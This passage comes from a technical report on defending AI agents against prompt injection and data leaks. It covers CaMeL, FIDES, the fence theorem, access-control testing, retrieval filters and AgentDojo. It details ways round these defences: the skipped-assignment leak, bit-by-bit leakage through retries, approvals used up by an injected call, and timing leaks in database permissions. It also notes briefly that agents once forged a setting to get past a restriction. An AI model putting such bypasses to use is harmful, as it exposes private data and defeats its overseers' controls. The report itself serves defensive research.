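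CaMeL's designers argue from its design that it is secure, but they do not prove it. A proof would have to cover secrets that leak through a program's decisions as well as through copying. For example, a program might e-mail an outsider "1" if a salary exceeds £40,000 and "0" otherwise. Both digits are public, so a check on their tags passes, but the outsider learns whether the salary exceeds £40,000. Dongol proves that an agent of this kind leaks when tags follow only the data. CaMeL's strict mode is meant to prevent this leak by also tagging values with the conditions that control them, but Dongol leaves its analysis to future work.

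Garby, Gordon and Sands (2026), in *AI Agents, Conversations, and Information Flow*, found a way around CaMeL's tracking of conditions. It uses a trick known since 1974, which works like this for a salary:

1. Set two public variables, A and B, to true.
2. If the salary exceeds £40,000, set A to false.
3. If A is true, set B to false.
4. If B is true, e-mail the outsider.

If the salary is high, step 2 sets A to false and tags it as secret. The interpreter then skips the assignment in step 3, so it never tags B. B is still true and public, so the e-mail goes out. If the salary is low, the interpreter skips step 2, step 3 sets B to false, and no e-mail goes out. The outsider can therefore tell whether the salary is high or low.

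Garby and colleagues found another leak in the code around the interpreter. When a program fails, an ordinary Python loop starts another attempt, and the interpreter does not track what information passes between attempts. Whether the policy blocks an attempt can depend on a secret, so each attempt can reveal one bit. Seventeen bits are enough to reveal any salary in whole pounds below £131,072. CaMeL censors error messages to reduce this leak, but without a formal guarantee.

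An outside attacker would struggle to exploit the skipped assignment, because the privileged model writes the program from a trusted request. But the flaw rules out the stronger claim that data stays inside whatever program the model writes.

### What CaMeL costs

AgentDojo, a widely used benchmark, gives agents 97 ordinary tasks in simulated office, Slack, banking and travel systems. Debenedetti and colleagues report that CaMeL solved 77% of the tasks, compared with 84% for an undefended system. *Indirect Prompt Injections* (2025) found that CaMeL with GPT-4o used 2.82 times as many input tokens and 2.73 times as many output tokens on the median task, so a company that pays by the token would pay nearly three times as much.

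Other teams have found much larger losses of usefulness. Garby and colleagues ran CaMeL on the banking tasks with two newer models. With its policy checks on, it completed 18 of 48 attempts with each model. With the checks off, it completed 32 with one model and 34 with the other. *SecureClaw* (2026) adapted the released code to run on all 97 tasks and reports that the adapted version solved 29. *Can CaMeLs Talk?* (2026) also found a substantial loss, and generally a smaller additional loss when it extended CaMeL to several cooperating agents.

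These results probably differ so much because the teams used different models, policies and adapted code, so the company should not assume that its own assistant would still be able to do 77% of its tasks. Any strict policy will also block some tasks. Several banking tasks, for example, require the agent to read a file and follow the instructions in it, which a rule against acting on untrusted text forbids.

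### FIDES and the flows it leaves out

CaMeL's privileged model writes its program in advance. FIDES, the system presented in *Securing AI Agents with Information-Flow Control* (Costa, Köpf and colleagues, 2025), instead lets the model choose each call after seeing earlier results, as an ordinary agent does. FIDES gives all data two labels, one listing the permitted readers and the other marking the data as trusted or untrusted. When the agent combines two pieces of data, only people who may read both may read the result, and the result is untrusted if either piece was. For example, if the employee and her manager may read a pay record, and the employee and her adviser may read an e-mail, only the employee may read a text based on both.

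A single untrusted e-mail would make the whole conversation untrusted and block most later actions. FIDES therefore stores data with a more restrictive label in a variable and shows the model only the variable's name. The model can pass the variable to a tool or have a quarantined model answer a question about it. The planner can also limit the answer to yes or no. Such an answer can carry little of an injected instruction, so a policy may let it influence the next step.

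Before a tool call, FIDES can apply two policies:

- A consequential action may go ahead only if trusted data alone determined the choice of tool and its arguments.
- Data may go out only if everyone who can read the channel may read the data.

The readers policy limits the damage from injections, though it does not stop them by itself. At worst, a hostile e-mail could cause the payslip to be sent to someone already entitled to see it. If the company enforces only the policy on consequential actions, the employee can still send her payslip to her lender, because her request is trusted. If it enforces both policies, someone must first add the lender to the payslip's readers.

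Costa and colleagues prove that their method can enforce explicit secrecy, a weaker property than noninterference. Explicit secrecy treats one particular sequence of steps as a function g from the stored data before the steps to the stored data after them. It requires that if two sets of stored data d₁ and d₂ agree on everything public, then g(d₁) and g(d₂) do too.

The definition does not cover what an attacker learns by seeing which sequence the agent took. Suppose the assistant fetches one web page when the salary is above £40,000 and another when it is below. Neither sequence copies the salary anywhere, so the agent satisfies explicit secrecy, even though the owner of the two pages learns whether the salary is above or below £40,000. Costa and colleagues leave out such flows deliberately, arguing that noninterference would essentially ban any call with publicly visible effects after a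 call that may read secrets. They also leave out timing and the size of network packets. Garby and colleagues reply that explicit secrecy is weakest where data and program steps are interchangeable, as they are in agents that write and run code.

FIDES also makes agents less useful. The table shows the average share of AgentDojo tasks completed with GPT-4o when nobody was attacking.

| Tasks completed (%) | Workspace | Travel | Banking | Slack |
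|---|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary agent, no checks | 75.0 | 70.0 | 98.8 | 93.3 |
| Ordinary agent with checks | 37.0 | 73.0 | 37.5 | 20.0 |
| FIDES with checks | 59.0 | 41.0 | 52.5 | 47.6 |

Hiding data in variables recovers some of the task completions lost to the checks, except in travel, where many tools are allowed to run on untrusted data anyway. A stronger model also helps, and with OpenAI's o1, FIDES completed 68% of the travel tasks. In the evaluation, Costa and colleagues labelled a data field as untrusted if at least one AgentDojo attack targeted it, but a company has to label its data without knowing where attackers will write. If it wrongly marks a field as trusted, the checks will let injections in that field through.

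### The LLMbda calculus

Garby and colleagues prove a property much closer to noninterference. Their LLMbda calculus is a small programming language for writing agents. Every value carries a label, and every step of a program passes the labels on. A program can prompt a model and copy or clear a conversation, so a developer can build the two-model split or another design. The model can also write code in the language, and that code runs under the same rules.

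The interpreter prevents the skipped-assignment leak by stopping the program with an error if a branch that depends on a secret tries to add a message to a public conversation.

Because a model's answers are random, the theorem compares probability distributions. Take two inputs that differ only in secrets, and suppose the program always finishes. An observer who is not entitled to the secrets then sees exactly the same distribution of results. If the program sometimes fails to finish, with probability p₁ on one input and p₂ on the other, the statistical distance between the two distributions is at most

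½ × (p₁ + p₂)

The theorem covers every program in the language, including those the model writes, and assumes nothing about the model's output. Garby and colleagues checked the proof in Lean. The theorems are about the same interpreter that calls the model, which they believe is a first for an agent. This removes a common gap, where researchers prove a design secure and a company runs different code. The proof does not cover the function that makes the network request to the model.

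Strict labels would block many ordinary tasks, so programs can relabel untrusted data as trusted, which is called endorsing it. A second theorem shows that no such relabelling can make a secret leak. The theorem does not rule out an agent obeying hostile text that a program has endorsed. In the tests by Garby and colleagues, both attacks that succeeded against their agent replaced a payment file that the user had asked the agent to follow. The developer also has to label the sources correctly and put a check on every sensitive tool. The theorems assume that all data sources are inside the program, but a real payroll system is outside it.

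### Security relative to an agent that never obeys

Dongol's framework, PlanTERS, compares the deployed agent with a reference agent that runs the same plan under the same monitor, but whose model never obeys untrusted content. The deployed agent is relatively secure if every leak it has also occurs in the reference agent. This definition is less strict than noninterference and doesn't require a release policy for each task.

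A leak here is a pair of runs in which the attacker sends the same messages, the secrets are s₁ in one run and s₂ in the other, and the attacker observes different things. Relative security then means:

for every leak between s₁ and s₂ in the deployed agent, there are messages m′ with which the reference agent also leaks between s₁ and s₂

The messages m′ can differ from the ones the attacker sent. Suppose the attacker e-mails the calendar assistant the instruction "send your calendar" instead of a meeting request, and the assistant obeys. The attacker could have got the same calendar with a genuine request, so the definition allows the disclosure. If the attacker also asks for a reset code and the assistant sends it, that is a leak under the definition, because no e-mail would make the reference agent send that code.

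Letting m′ vary with the secrets can hide a large disclosure. Suppose the personnel assistant confirms salaries for lenders by answering yes or no to a proposed figure. For any two salaries, some figure would get different answers, so the reference agent's answers can distinguish any pair. An injection that sends the exact salary then counts as relatively secure, although an honest answer reveals only one bit. Dongol describes this problem in general form and defines a stricter, uniform version of relative security in which m′ may not depend on the secrets. His main theorem also holds for the uniform version.

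### The fence theorem

PlanTERS covers agents that plan before they act. A trusted planner turns the user's request into a fixed list of steps before any untrusted content arrives, and a monitor allows or denies every read and tool call. The attacker chooses which texts the model treats as instructions, what action each one specifies, and at which steps the model follows them. Each instruction the model follows becomes a tool call inserted before the next planned step, and that call can contain anything in the agent's memory.

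A fence is a rule in the monitor that withdraws tools when the agent first reads untrusted content. The fence theorem states that every plan is relatively secure if the fence permanently withdraws every tool an injection can call.

The proof matches the two agents step by step. The model can follow an injected instruction only after untrusted content has entered its context, and by then the monitor denies the resulting call. A denied call changes nothing that the attacker can see, so the reference agent waits. Every other step comes from the plan, and both agents take it the same way. Each run of the deployed agent therefore has a matching reference run with the same secrets, messages and observations.

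The theorem depends on several conditions:

- Each injection is a single call. An injected program could instead overwrite a variable that the plan later sends, and the fence would not stop the plan's own call.
- The model obeys on a schedule fixed in advance, so it cannot decide whether to obey by looking at a secret or at the monitor's response.
- No trusted input gives back a tool that the fence has withdrawn.
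- The attacker sees the contents and order of messages but not their timing.
- The run comes to an end. For an endless run, the theorem needs the extra condition that the model cannot keep obeying injections for ever.

The fixed schedule is the least realistic of these. An attacker can easily write "if the salary is above £50,000, send it to me", and agents often try something else after a refusal. The fence would deny those calls as well, so extending the theorem seems plausible, but Dongol leaves that to future work.

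A fence also blocks calls that the plan itself requires. If the employee asks the assistant to read an e-mail and reply to it, the fence removes the sending tool before the assistant can reply. Relative security does not measure this loss, because the reference agent loses the tool too. A monitor that refuses everything would satisfy relative security, so the company has to test separately whether the assistant can still do its work.

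### Where the fence goes

In three of Dongol's examples, the plan itself withdraws the sending tool at a chosen step. The table applies these examples to the personnel assistant.

| Example | Order of steps | What an injected message can carry |
|---|---|---|
| Late fence | Read the e-mail, read the pay record, withdraw sending | The pay record and anything already in memory |
| Middle fence | Read the e-mail, withdraw sending, read the pay record | Anything already in memory, such as data from an earlier session |
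| Early fence | Withdraw sending, read the e-mail, read the pay record | Nothing |

The middle fence never lets the agent hold both the pay record and the ability to send it, but it leaves a gap after the e-mail arrives, when an injection can send whatever the agent remembers from before. The early fence has no such gap, and Dongol proves it secure against every attack in which each injection is a single call.

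An assistant that handles a series of requests must eventually get its tools back. In one example, each new trusted report restores the sending tool while a hostile e-mail from the day before is still in the model's context, and the model then sends the new report to the attacker. In the secure version, the assistant gets its tools back only when a new session starts with an empty context.

### Approving a tool or an exact call

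A fence rules out any task that has to send something after reading an outsider's message. The company could instead ask the employee to approve each message, but this can fail if her approval simply allows the next use of the sending tool. Suppose the assistant reads an e-mail containing injected instructions, and the employee approves a reply. Before the plan sends that reply, the model can follow the injected instructions and send out her private data under her approval. The injected message also uses up the approval, so the monitor blocks the reply she wanted to send.

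If she approves the exact message instead, an injected call succeeds only when it sends that message. Dongol proves that this is secure against an attacker who sees the contents and order of messages, provided every injected call uses the sending tool and the model does not keep obeying forever. An attacker who can also time messages may still learn that the private data equals the approved reply, because in that case the injected call sends the reply one step early. A match is unlikely for a long reply, but with a short answer such as "yes" the timing could reveal something.

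### Twenty-five test cases

Dongol proved or refuted relative security for 25 small example agents in Isabelle/HOL, a program that checks every step of a formal proof. Ten are secure and nine leak. Whether the other six are secure depends on what the attacker can see or on what the model and its injected programs can do. For six of the ten secure agents, the proof covers only the attack in the example, so it does not show that the same defence would stop other injections.

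Several of the examples model defences that companies might otherwise trust:

- Spotlighting marks untrusted text and asks the model not to obey it. It leaks for every possible marking, because a worst-case model can treat the marked text exactly as it would the original. It is secure only if the model honours the marking, which is the very thing in doubt.
- A limit of one outgoing message fails if the injection sends its message before the plan does. It works if the plan sends its own message before any untrusted content arrives.
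- A list of approved web addresses stops an injection from attaching a secret to a request. But an injection can fetch an approved page when a secret has one value and a forbidden page otherwise, and an attacker who sees whether the request went out learns the value.
- Tags in the style of CaMeL keep private notes from leaving in a reply, but they block the honest reply too. They also leak if the attacker can see the contents of refused messages.

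The results do not carry over when the tools change. One example agent is secure with only an inbox or only a tool for fetching web pages, but leaks when it has both. Removing a tool can also make an agent insecure by this definition, because the reference agent may lose the disclosure that matched the injected one. The company would therefore have to redo its analysis after every change to the assistant's tools.

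Dongol used an AI coding tool to help write the proofs, which run to about 31,600 lines with their definitions. Isabelle checked every proof.

### How a true theorem can fail to protect a product

Dongol lists seven assumptions about the running system. If the company broke any of them, the theorem would still be true but would no longer apply to the company's assistant.

| Assumption | What it requires | How the personnel assistant could break it |
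|---|---|---|
| Trusted execution | A trusted interpreter runs the plan, and the model cannot skip or change steps | A developer lets the model rewrite the remaining steps when one fails |
| Complete mediation | The model reaches tools and untrusted sources only through the monitor, one request at a time | A script tool opens its own network connection |
| Mediated reads | Untrusted content enters the context only after the monitor allows the read | The application loads recent e-mails into the prompt in advance to save time |
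| Silent denials | A refused request has no effect that the attacker can see | The assistant replies to the sender that it was unable to forward the pay record |
| Limited observation | The attacker sees neither the monitor's state nor the agent's internal steps | Displaying a summary loads an image from the attacker's server |
| Fresh sessions | A new session clears everything the model kept from untrusted content | A memory feature saves an instruction from a hostile e-mail and loads it the next day |
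| Trusted channels | The attacker cannot write to the sources of trusted inputs | The assistant trusts a calendar that accepts invitations from outsiders |

Complete mediation is Anderson's requirement that a monitor always be invoked. Dongol says that a test harness satisfies both complete mediation and mediated reads if it checks every call and fetch before running it, as AgentDojo's does. Whether a given product satisfies them has to be tested.

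Other attacks, such as **side channels**, fall outside the theory. If the assistant streams its answer word by word over an encrypted connection, someone watching the network might guess the words from the packet sizes. The theorem doesn't cover packet sizes, so it would remain true despite this leak.

**The planner's correctness** is also out of scope. Suppose the employee asks the assistant to send the holiday rota to the team, but the planner misunderstands and writes a plan that sends the salary list instead. The reference agent runs the same plan and sends the same list, so relative security does not count this as a leak.

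The most important exclusion is probably agents whose model chooses every call. This is the usual kind of agent, which reads each result and then decides what to do next. It has no plan made before the untrusted content arrived, so there is no reference agent to compare it with. If the company switches its assistant from fixed plans to this kind of loop to give users more flexibility, the theorem no longer applies, even if the monitor stays the same.

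PlanTERS also leaves out tools whose answer depends on the call, such as a search engine run by the attacker, who would see a query containing private data and then choose the reply. It does not cover injections that cause harm without leaking anything, so an e-mail could get the assistant to change the bank account that receives an employee's salary. It also excludes several agents working together, so the theorem would not extend to a finance agent that receives a request from the personnel assistant. It does not estimate how likely or how large a leak is. Dongol also lists tool poisoning as out of scope, although in an appendix he models two such attacks by treating tool descriptions as untrusted content.

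### Verified authorisation engines

A fence decides whether a tool is available. The enforcement layer must also decide whether a particular manager may read a particular pay record, and some software that makes such decisions comes with machine-checked proofs. One example is Cedar, Amazon's open-source policy language. A company using Cedar writes rules such as "managers may read the pay records of people who report to them". The application sends Cedar a request naming the user, the action and the record, and Cedar returns allow or deny.

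Cedar's developers wrote a model of its decision procedure in Lean. They proved, among other things, that the model denies any request that no rule permits, and that a rule forbidding a request always overrides rules permitting it. Customers run a separate program written in Rust. The developers compare the two on large numbers of randomly generated requests, which gives evidence but not proof that the Rust program behaves like the model. The interpreter by Garby and colleagues does not have this gap between the proofs and the running software.

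This is useful evidence for the access claim, because a reviewer does not have to worry that two rules interact in some undocumented way. Analysis tools for Cedar can also compare two sets of rules over all possible requests. Before changing its rules, the company could use these tools to check that the new version permits nothing the old version denied.

As with any reference monitor, the proofs don't show that the rules are the right ones or that the application calls Cedar on every access path. If the search index is unprotected, or the application uses a single service account for all users, payslips could reach the wrong person even when every decision Cedar makes is correct.

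An engine of this kind contributes much less to the flow claim. It decides each request from the user, the action, the record and any other facts the application supplies. In the case of the stranger's e-mail, Cedar would correctly allow both the reading of the salary and the outgoing message. It could block the outgoing message only if the application supplied the fact that the message contained her salary or that a stranger's e-mail had prompted it. The application would need something like the labels in FIDES to track either fact.

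## Tests that replace the model with an attacker

The proofs about the surrounding software assume that the model may produce any output. A tester can make the same assumption by replacing the model with a short program, which removes the need to write hostile prompts. The program signs in as a chosen user, issues any tool call with any arguments, and records what comes back. If an employee's session returns a colleague's pay record, the access claim is false.

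A test program can replace the model because a prompt can influence an ordinary access check only through the calls the model makes. In *Privacy Conductor* (2026), for example, the check depends on the user's role and relationship to a document, not on the text of the request. A cleverly worded e-mail can at most make the model issue some call, and the test program can issue that call directly. This method doesn't work for a filter that is itself a model, because the wording can affect the filter's decision.

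In *Securing the Agent*, Arceo and Narsing (2026) sent 90 injection prompts per configuration to a document search shared by three simulated client organisations with 100 documents each. With access checks off, 56 of the 90 prompts retrieved another organisation's data when the server ran the agent, and 72 did when the client ran it. With the checks on, none did. Plain questions about another organisation's documents also leaked data in 98–100% of 300 attempts when the checks were off, so the leaks came from the search returning whatever matched best, not from the injections.

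### Listing the paths into the context

The tester first lists every path by which data can reach the model. She starts with the paths in the company's assurance case, such as document search and session memory, and adds shared files, caches, and logs if the assistant has a tool that can search them. *Systematization of Knowledge* (2025) describes experiments in which attackers recovered large parts of other users' queries from a shared service, and suggests that operators may need to stop users sharing caches. *Burn-After-Use for Preventing Data Leakage through a Secure Multi-Tenant Architecture* (2026) measures leaks through shared logs separately from leaks through answers, which is sensible because the two have different causes.

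Leaks are easier to spot with marker records, which are fake records that each contain a string found nowhere else, such as an invented employee's salary of £41,073.19. The tester plants at least one in each class of data and searches for the strings after every call. The search has to cover the whole context, since a model can give a harmless answer after reading a record it should not have received. This method finds exact copies but can miss a summary that says the invented employee earns "just over forty thousand".

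Testers could easily overlook memory as a path for leaks. Liu (2026), in *Audience-Bound Persistent Memory*, generated 10,000 artificial histories of private and group conversations and checked the exact text assembled for the model. A search that ranked memories only by relevance put forbidden items into 82% of 100,000 contexts. Two designs that checked permissions before ranking put none into 200,000 contexts. Liu's generator deliberately planted tempting facts about other people, so the 82% does not estimate how often real products leak. The zero result was expected from the design, so the experiment mainly shows that the code followed the design on the paths Liu tested.

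### Whose identity a request carries

A permission check works only if it receives the identity of the person making the request. Carlay demonstrated the problem to one public agency by running two queries side by side from its AI application. Both succeeded, and neither included the identity of the person who had submitted it. For the personnel assistant, the test program can request the same pay record first as an employee and then as a payroll officer. The tester should also check the database log to see which account each query used, because a filter in the application may produce the right answers even though every query runs under one powerful service account. Any path that skips the filter will then have access to everything.

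The usual remedy is to pass the user's identity with the request. AWS's *Authorizing access to data with RAG implementations* shows how to do this for retrieval-augmented generation (RAG), in which an application fetches documents and adds them to the prompt. The application exchanges the user's sign-in token for temporary credentials in that user's name and uses them to check what the storage system lets the user read.

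Identity can also get lost when one agent hands work to another. *Authorization Propagation in Multi-Agent AI Systems* (2026) requires each handover to be explicit, limited to the task and recorded. To test this, the program can ask for a colleague's record through the finance agent instead of directly, and the system should still refuse.

In a group chat, the person asking is not the only reader. *Enterprise AI Must Enforce Participant-Aware Access Control* (2025) argues that retrieval must check the permissions of everyone involved. If a manager asks about one report's salary in a chat that includes another, checking only the manager's permissions discloses it to both. Liu's rule handles this case. Let V be the people who can see the current conversation, and A(m) the people who may see item m. Ignoring special grants and withdrawn items, m may enter the context only if

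V ⊆ A(m)

People may read a summary made from several items only if they may read every one of those items. If the system cannot identify someone in the chat, only public items may enter.

These checks depend on the system identifying the user correctly. Liu notes that if the system mistakes one person for another, the check will work as designed but enforce the wrong decision. Arceo and Narsing used a mock sign-in service, so they didn't test how a real system identifies users.

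### The table of roles, tools and records

Suppose the personnel assistant has four roles, ten tools and six classes of record: pay, bank details, absences, appraisals, policy documents and e-mail. The table then has

4 × 10 × 6 = 240 cells

Each cell states what a role may obtain from a tool for one class of record. For pay records, the entries for four of the tools might be:

| Tool | Employee | Manager | Payroll officer | IT administrator |
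|---|---|---|---|---|
| Pay-record lookup | Own | Own and current reports' | Everyone's | Own |
| Document search | Own payslips | Own payslips | Everyone's payslips | Own payslips |
| Session memory | Own | Own and current reports' | Everyone's | Own |
| Salary averages | None | Own team, five people or more | Any group of five or more | None |

Most cells need several calls. For the manager's lookup, the program might request her own record, a current report's, a former report's, another manager's, one that does not exist, and two together when she may read only one of them. At six calls per cell, the whole table takes 1,440 calls, and a program can repeat them all before every release. Prompts can't be covered this way because the number of possible prompts is unlimited.

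There are finitely many cells but unlimited possible arguments, because an employee number could be any string. The tester therefore assumes, for example, that the code treats all former reports alike. Randomly generated arguments help to check this assumption, and a reviewer can read the code. The program should also try to change the settings that the checks rely on, since agents in an earlier experiment got round a restriction by forging a setting.

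RAND's *Access Controls* repeats OWASP's advice to deny access by default and to write tests for the permission logic. But tests that check only for denials are too easy to pass. *Deny Without Disabling* (2026) points out that a system that blocks everything scores the same on them as one that blocks only what it should. Blocking the employee's lookup is therefore little evidence that the controls work unless the payroll officer's lookup succeeds.

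That paper's pairing of cases also helps show what a check depends on. If the tester keeps the call the same and changes only the true permission, for instance by moving an employee to another manager's team, the result should change. If the tester instead keeps the permission the same and adds a false claim to the call, such as "acting for the payroll officer", the result should stay the same.

Some leaks occur before the assistant returns any record. If an employee asks about "the Jones investigation" and the assistant replies, "Do you mean Martin Jones or Priya Jones?", it has disclosed that both are under investigation. *Beyond Document Retrieval* (2026) therefore recommends applying permissions before showing the user possible matches. It also separates permission to see a person's record from permission to see particular fields in it, so a manager might see a salary but not a bank account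 number.

A table of single calls can miss what several calls reveal together. If a team of ten has an average salary of £43,000, and nine of its members have an average of £42,000, the tenth person earns

10 × £43,000 − 9 × £42,000 = £52,000

Both requests satisfy the rule about groups of five or more. *Authorization Propagation in Multi-Agent AI Systems* requires rules that can limit such combinations of requests, and the test program must check those rules with sequences of calls.

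Arceo and Narsing published the largest table among these studies, but it covers only 48 combinations. They found that their system decided all of them correctly.

### Breaking a check on purpose

If all 1,440 calls give the expected results, the access checks may be working, or the tests may be too weak to detect a fault. The tester can check the tests by deliberately breaking the code. For example, she can delete the line that compares the requested employee with the manager's list of reports, then rerun the tests. At least one test should fail.

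Programmers call this mutation testing, and each altered version is a mutant. Useful mutants for the personnel assistant include a check that allows access when the permission service is down, one that looks only at the first record in a list, and one that uses yesterday's permissions. If the tests still pass after a change, the tester has to find out why. The tests may never have run that check, or a second layer, such as the database's own permissions, may have blocked the call. If a second layer blocked it, she has to test each layer with the other switched off.

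Liu's tests detected 71 mutants. Liu also ran 94 tests comparing two versions of the memory system that stored and searched data differently, and all 94 passed. Such comparisons can catch errors that only one version makes, but both versions shared the code for the permission rule, so a mistake in that rule would have affected both. Most of these tests ran on an earlier revision of the system, and Liu repeated only 30 selected checks on the revision used in the main experiment.

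### Where to put the retrieval filter

Document search needs its own tests, because a search engine ranks documents by relevance, regardless of whether the user may read them. A company can filter before retrieval, so that the search covers only permitted documents, or search everything and remove the forbidden results afterwards. OpenFGA, a permission-checking service, describes filtering afterwards as the most common approach. A third option is to check the user's permission in the system that holds the original document, just before passing the text to the model.

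| Where the check happens | Main advantage | How it can fail | A useful test |
|---|---|---|---|
| Before retrieval | Forbidden documents take up no places in the results | The index has old or incorrect permissions | Withdraw access and search again |
| After retrieval | It works with any search engine | Too few permitted documents survive, or rankings reveal hidden ones | Add many forbidden documents that match the query |
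| At the source | It uses the owner's current rules | The application reuses an old answer, or finds a copy with looser permissions | Withdraw access, then copy a marker record into a shared file |

AWS recommends checking permissions at the source because search indexes copy them only periodically, and because a user may belong to hundreds of groups. In its example, Bob, who works in sales and on Project A, asks about the status of his project. A filter on the index removes documents labelled "highly confidential" but lets through a document from Project C, which Bob isn't allowed to read. The application then asks the storage system which folders Bob can read, and drops that document.

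Even this design can use stale permissions. AWS's application keeps the list of folders and reuses it for later questions until it requests a new one or the user's token expires. The tester can measure the delay by removing a manager's access and repeating the same call until the assistant refuses. *Beyond Similarity Search* (2026) measured an average gap of 3.54 milliseconds between updating a document's permissions and other details in one system and updating its search entry in another. That gap was the time the second write took, so a company that updates its index nightly will have a much longer one.

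None of the three placements of the access check helps when someone pastes a salary table into meeting notes that the whole company can read, because the check correctly finds that everyone may open the notes. If the company claims that its access controls cover copies, it also needs a rule for the copies' permissions. In one of Carlay's projects, every passage in the index inherited the classification of its source, but this depends on correct labels. The survey *Protection Is Not One Event* (2026) reports that some graph-based search defences leaked when 5–10% of the labels were wrong.

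Filtering after retrieval can hide permitted documents as well as forbidden ones. If a search fetches the 25 best matches and the user isn't allowed to read any of them, she gets nothing, even if the 26th is permitted and would have answered her question. *Filtered Approximate Nearest Neighbor Search in Vector Databases* (2026) describes this shortfall as a general risk. When Arceo and Narsing filtered results after searching 100 passages, they found all the relevant permitted ones. With 50,000 passages, they found only 0.2% of them. Liu found no loss from filtering after retrieval, but the search fetched 20 candidates and the filter had at most eight planted distractors to remove.

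Studies report very different results for filtering after the search, probably because they counted different things. *Protection Is Not One Event* cites an experiment by Namboothiri in which this approach exposed unauthorised text in 86.1% of basic queries. Liu measured zero, as did Arceo and Narsing, but both studies counted only what remained after the filter. Namboothiri may have also counted text that reached a ranking model, since some systems rank search results before filtering them, and Liu summarises Namboothiri's position as requiring permission checks before any learned component. A company should record both what reaches the ranking model and what remains after the filter, especially if an outside provider runs the ranking model.

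Where the code runs also matters. Arceo and Narsing got no leaks when the client program called the protected search, but a dishonest client could call the unprotected search instead, so the test program should call every address that a user's device can reach. *Beyond Similarity Search* similarly argues for putting the filter in the database. Simulated bugs in an application's filter caused leaks in only 2 of 1,000 queries (0.2%), compared with none when the database filtered the rows. The rate depends on which bugs the researchers chose to simulate.

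### Hidden records that change visible answers

A database that returns only permitted rows can still reveal the others. *Plaintext Recovery Against Post-Filtering Access Control* (Espiritu and Cash, 2026) demonstrated this against row-level security in PostgreSQL, a widely used database. Row-level security attaches the permission rule to the data, and Carlay recommends it as the first control to adopt. To save time, though, PostgreSQL sometimes runs the user's search over all rows and then applies the rule to the matches. If a hidden row matches, PostgreSQL has to check it against the rule, so the reply takes slightly longer.

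An attacker can use this delay to ask yes-or-no questions, such as whether there is a hidden row for employee 7 with a salary below £65,536 and, if so, whether the salary is below £32,768. As with CaMeL's retries, seventeen answers are enough to find the salary, though the attacker must repeat each question to allow for timing noise. Espiritu and Cash ran a larger attack on a table with a million social security numbers out of a billion possible values. It recovered 99.99% of them in about two and a half hours, using some 40 million queries.

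An employee typing into a chat window would struggle to measure how long the database takes to respond, because the model's output adds several seconds. The risk is greater if the assistant can run scripts that query the database and measure the delay. Espiritu and Cash fixed the leak in their example by changing both the index and how the permission rule was written, so that the search examined only the user's own part of the table. The attacker's test for hidden rows then did no better than guessing. Either change alone left the test 100% accurate. The fix does not suit every permission rule.

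Search rankings can leak in a similar way. Elasticsearch and OpenSearch, two common search systems, give rare words more weight. If n of N documents contain a word, its weight is

log(1 + (N − n + 0.5) / (n + 0.5))

Suppose an employee uploads a document containing "Kestrel", which she suspects is the code name for a round of redundancies. In a collection of 1,000 documents, the word has a weight of 6.50 if only her document contains it, and 5.99 if one hidden document does too. She can therefore tell from her own document's score whether the hidden one exists. Espiritu and Cash also showed that an attacker can use autocomplete searches to find unknown words letter by letter.

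All 240 cells could pass while these leaks remain, because the user is allowed to read every returned record. The test program also has to compare scores, counts and response times.

### Paired runs for the flow claim

The flow claim covers everything that leaves the system, so it needs a different test. The tester can test noninterference with two copies of the personnel assistant that differ only in one secret, such as a salary of £41,000 in one and £52,000 in the other. She gives both the same e-mails and compares everything the attacker could see.

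The tester must decide whether the attacker can also see timing and refused requests, because the verdicts on some of Dongol's examples depend on this. For the personnel assistant, the comparison should include e-mails, web addresses, error messages, and the number and timing of outgoing requests. The two copies also need the same clock settings and random numbers, or they will differ for reasons unrelated to the salary.

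The test program that replaces the model can easily create the worst case by reading the user's own pay record and trying to send it to an outsider by every available route. If the enforcement layer has only an engine like Cedar, the salary reaches the outsider, and the company learns that its flow claim depends on the model refusing to send it. If the layer uses labels like those in FIDES, the paired runs can show whether a blocked e-mail itself reveals anything.

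If two runs of the same copy always agree but runs of the two copies differ, the secret has affected what the attacker sees. The tester then has to check whether the company allows that disclosure, since a payslip sent to the user's mortgage lender should change when the user's salary changes. The tester doesn't need to work out which instruction caused the difference or what the attacker intended.

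Two matching runs prove much less. Comparing runs with salaries of £41,000 and £52,000 will expose a program that behaves differently above £50,000, but not one that does so only above £60,000. The program could also leak through a channel the tester did not record, or start leaking only after a particular e-mail.

Feng and Stiller (2026), in *Checking Leakage Witnesses versus Certifying Bounded Non-Leakage*, measured how much a partial search can miss. They planted secrets in language models and tested every prompt in a set of 4,096 for each combination of secret and model. Thirty combinations leaked. Testing only 256 randomly chosen prompts for each would have missed every leak in 41% of those combinations on average. When only one of the 4,096 prompts leaks, a random sample of 256 misses it 15 times out of 16. The same arithmetic applies to random samples of tool calls or pairs of salaries.

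The tester can also make paired runs with the real model, but the model's answers may vary even when nothing else changes. *Attributing Security Outcomes in LLM-Agent Evaluations* (2026) therefore compares how often each outcome occurs over repeated runs. Suppose the assistant sends an e-mail to the outsider in 12 of 100 runs with the lower salary and 19 of 100 with the higher one. Before attributing the difference to the salary, the tester needs to know how much the count varies between batches of 100 runs with the same salary.

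## Attack experiments on complete systems

The test programs described so far issue tool calls themselves, so they show what the enforcement layer would let a hostile model do, but not how often an outsider gets the real model to do it. The company needs to know this wherever its protection still depends on the model, such as in a filter that reads incoming e-mail, or a rule that lets the assistant write to a mortgage adviser but leaves the content of the message to the model. Researchers study these cases by attacking the complete system, with the model, tools and defences all running.

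### How AgentDojo works

These experiments usually use AgentDojo, the benchmark behind the task-completion figures for CaMeL and FIDES. Some of CaMeL's designers helped create it in 2024. Each attacked case pairs a user's task with an attacker's goal. *Adaptive Evaluation of Out-of-Band Defenses Against Prompt Injection in LLM Agents* (Narisetty, Kore and colleagues, 2026) traces one such case. The user asks how many appointments she has on 15 May. The description of a calendar event contains instructions to send a security code from her e-mail to an outside address and then delete the e-mail. The agent reads these instructions when it looks up her appointments, and either follows them or answers the question.

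AgentDojo combines 97 user tasks with attackers' goals to make 629 attacked cases. When the agent stops, the benchmark checks whether it completed the user's task and whether it carried out the attacker's goal. Utility is the share of user tasks that the agent completes, and researchers report it with and without an attack. The attack success rate is the share of attacked cases in which the agent carries out the attacker's goal, so a rate of 1% means about six successful attacks.

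The benchmark counts all attacker goals equally. Sending the security code to a stranger would break the company's flow claim. But in several examples from *The Attacker Moves Second* (Nasr, Carlini and colleagues, 2025), the attacker only wants the agent to e-mail a fixed greeting to a stranger. If the attack succeeds, the agent has wrongly obeyed an outsider, but no private data has leaked. The company can't tell from an overall success rate how many of the successes were leaks.

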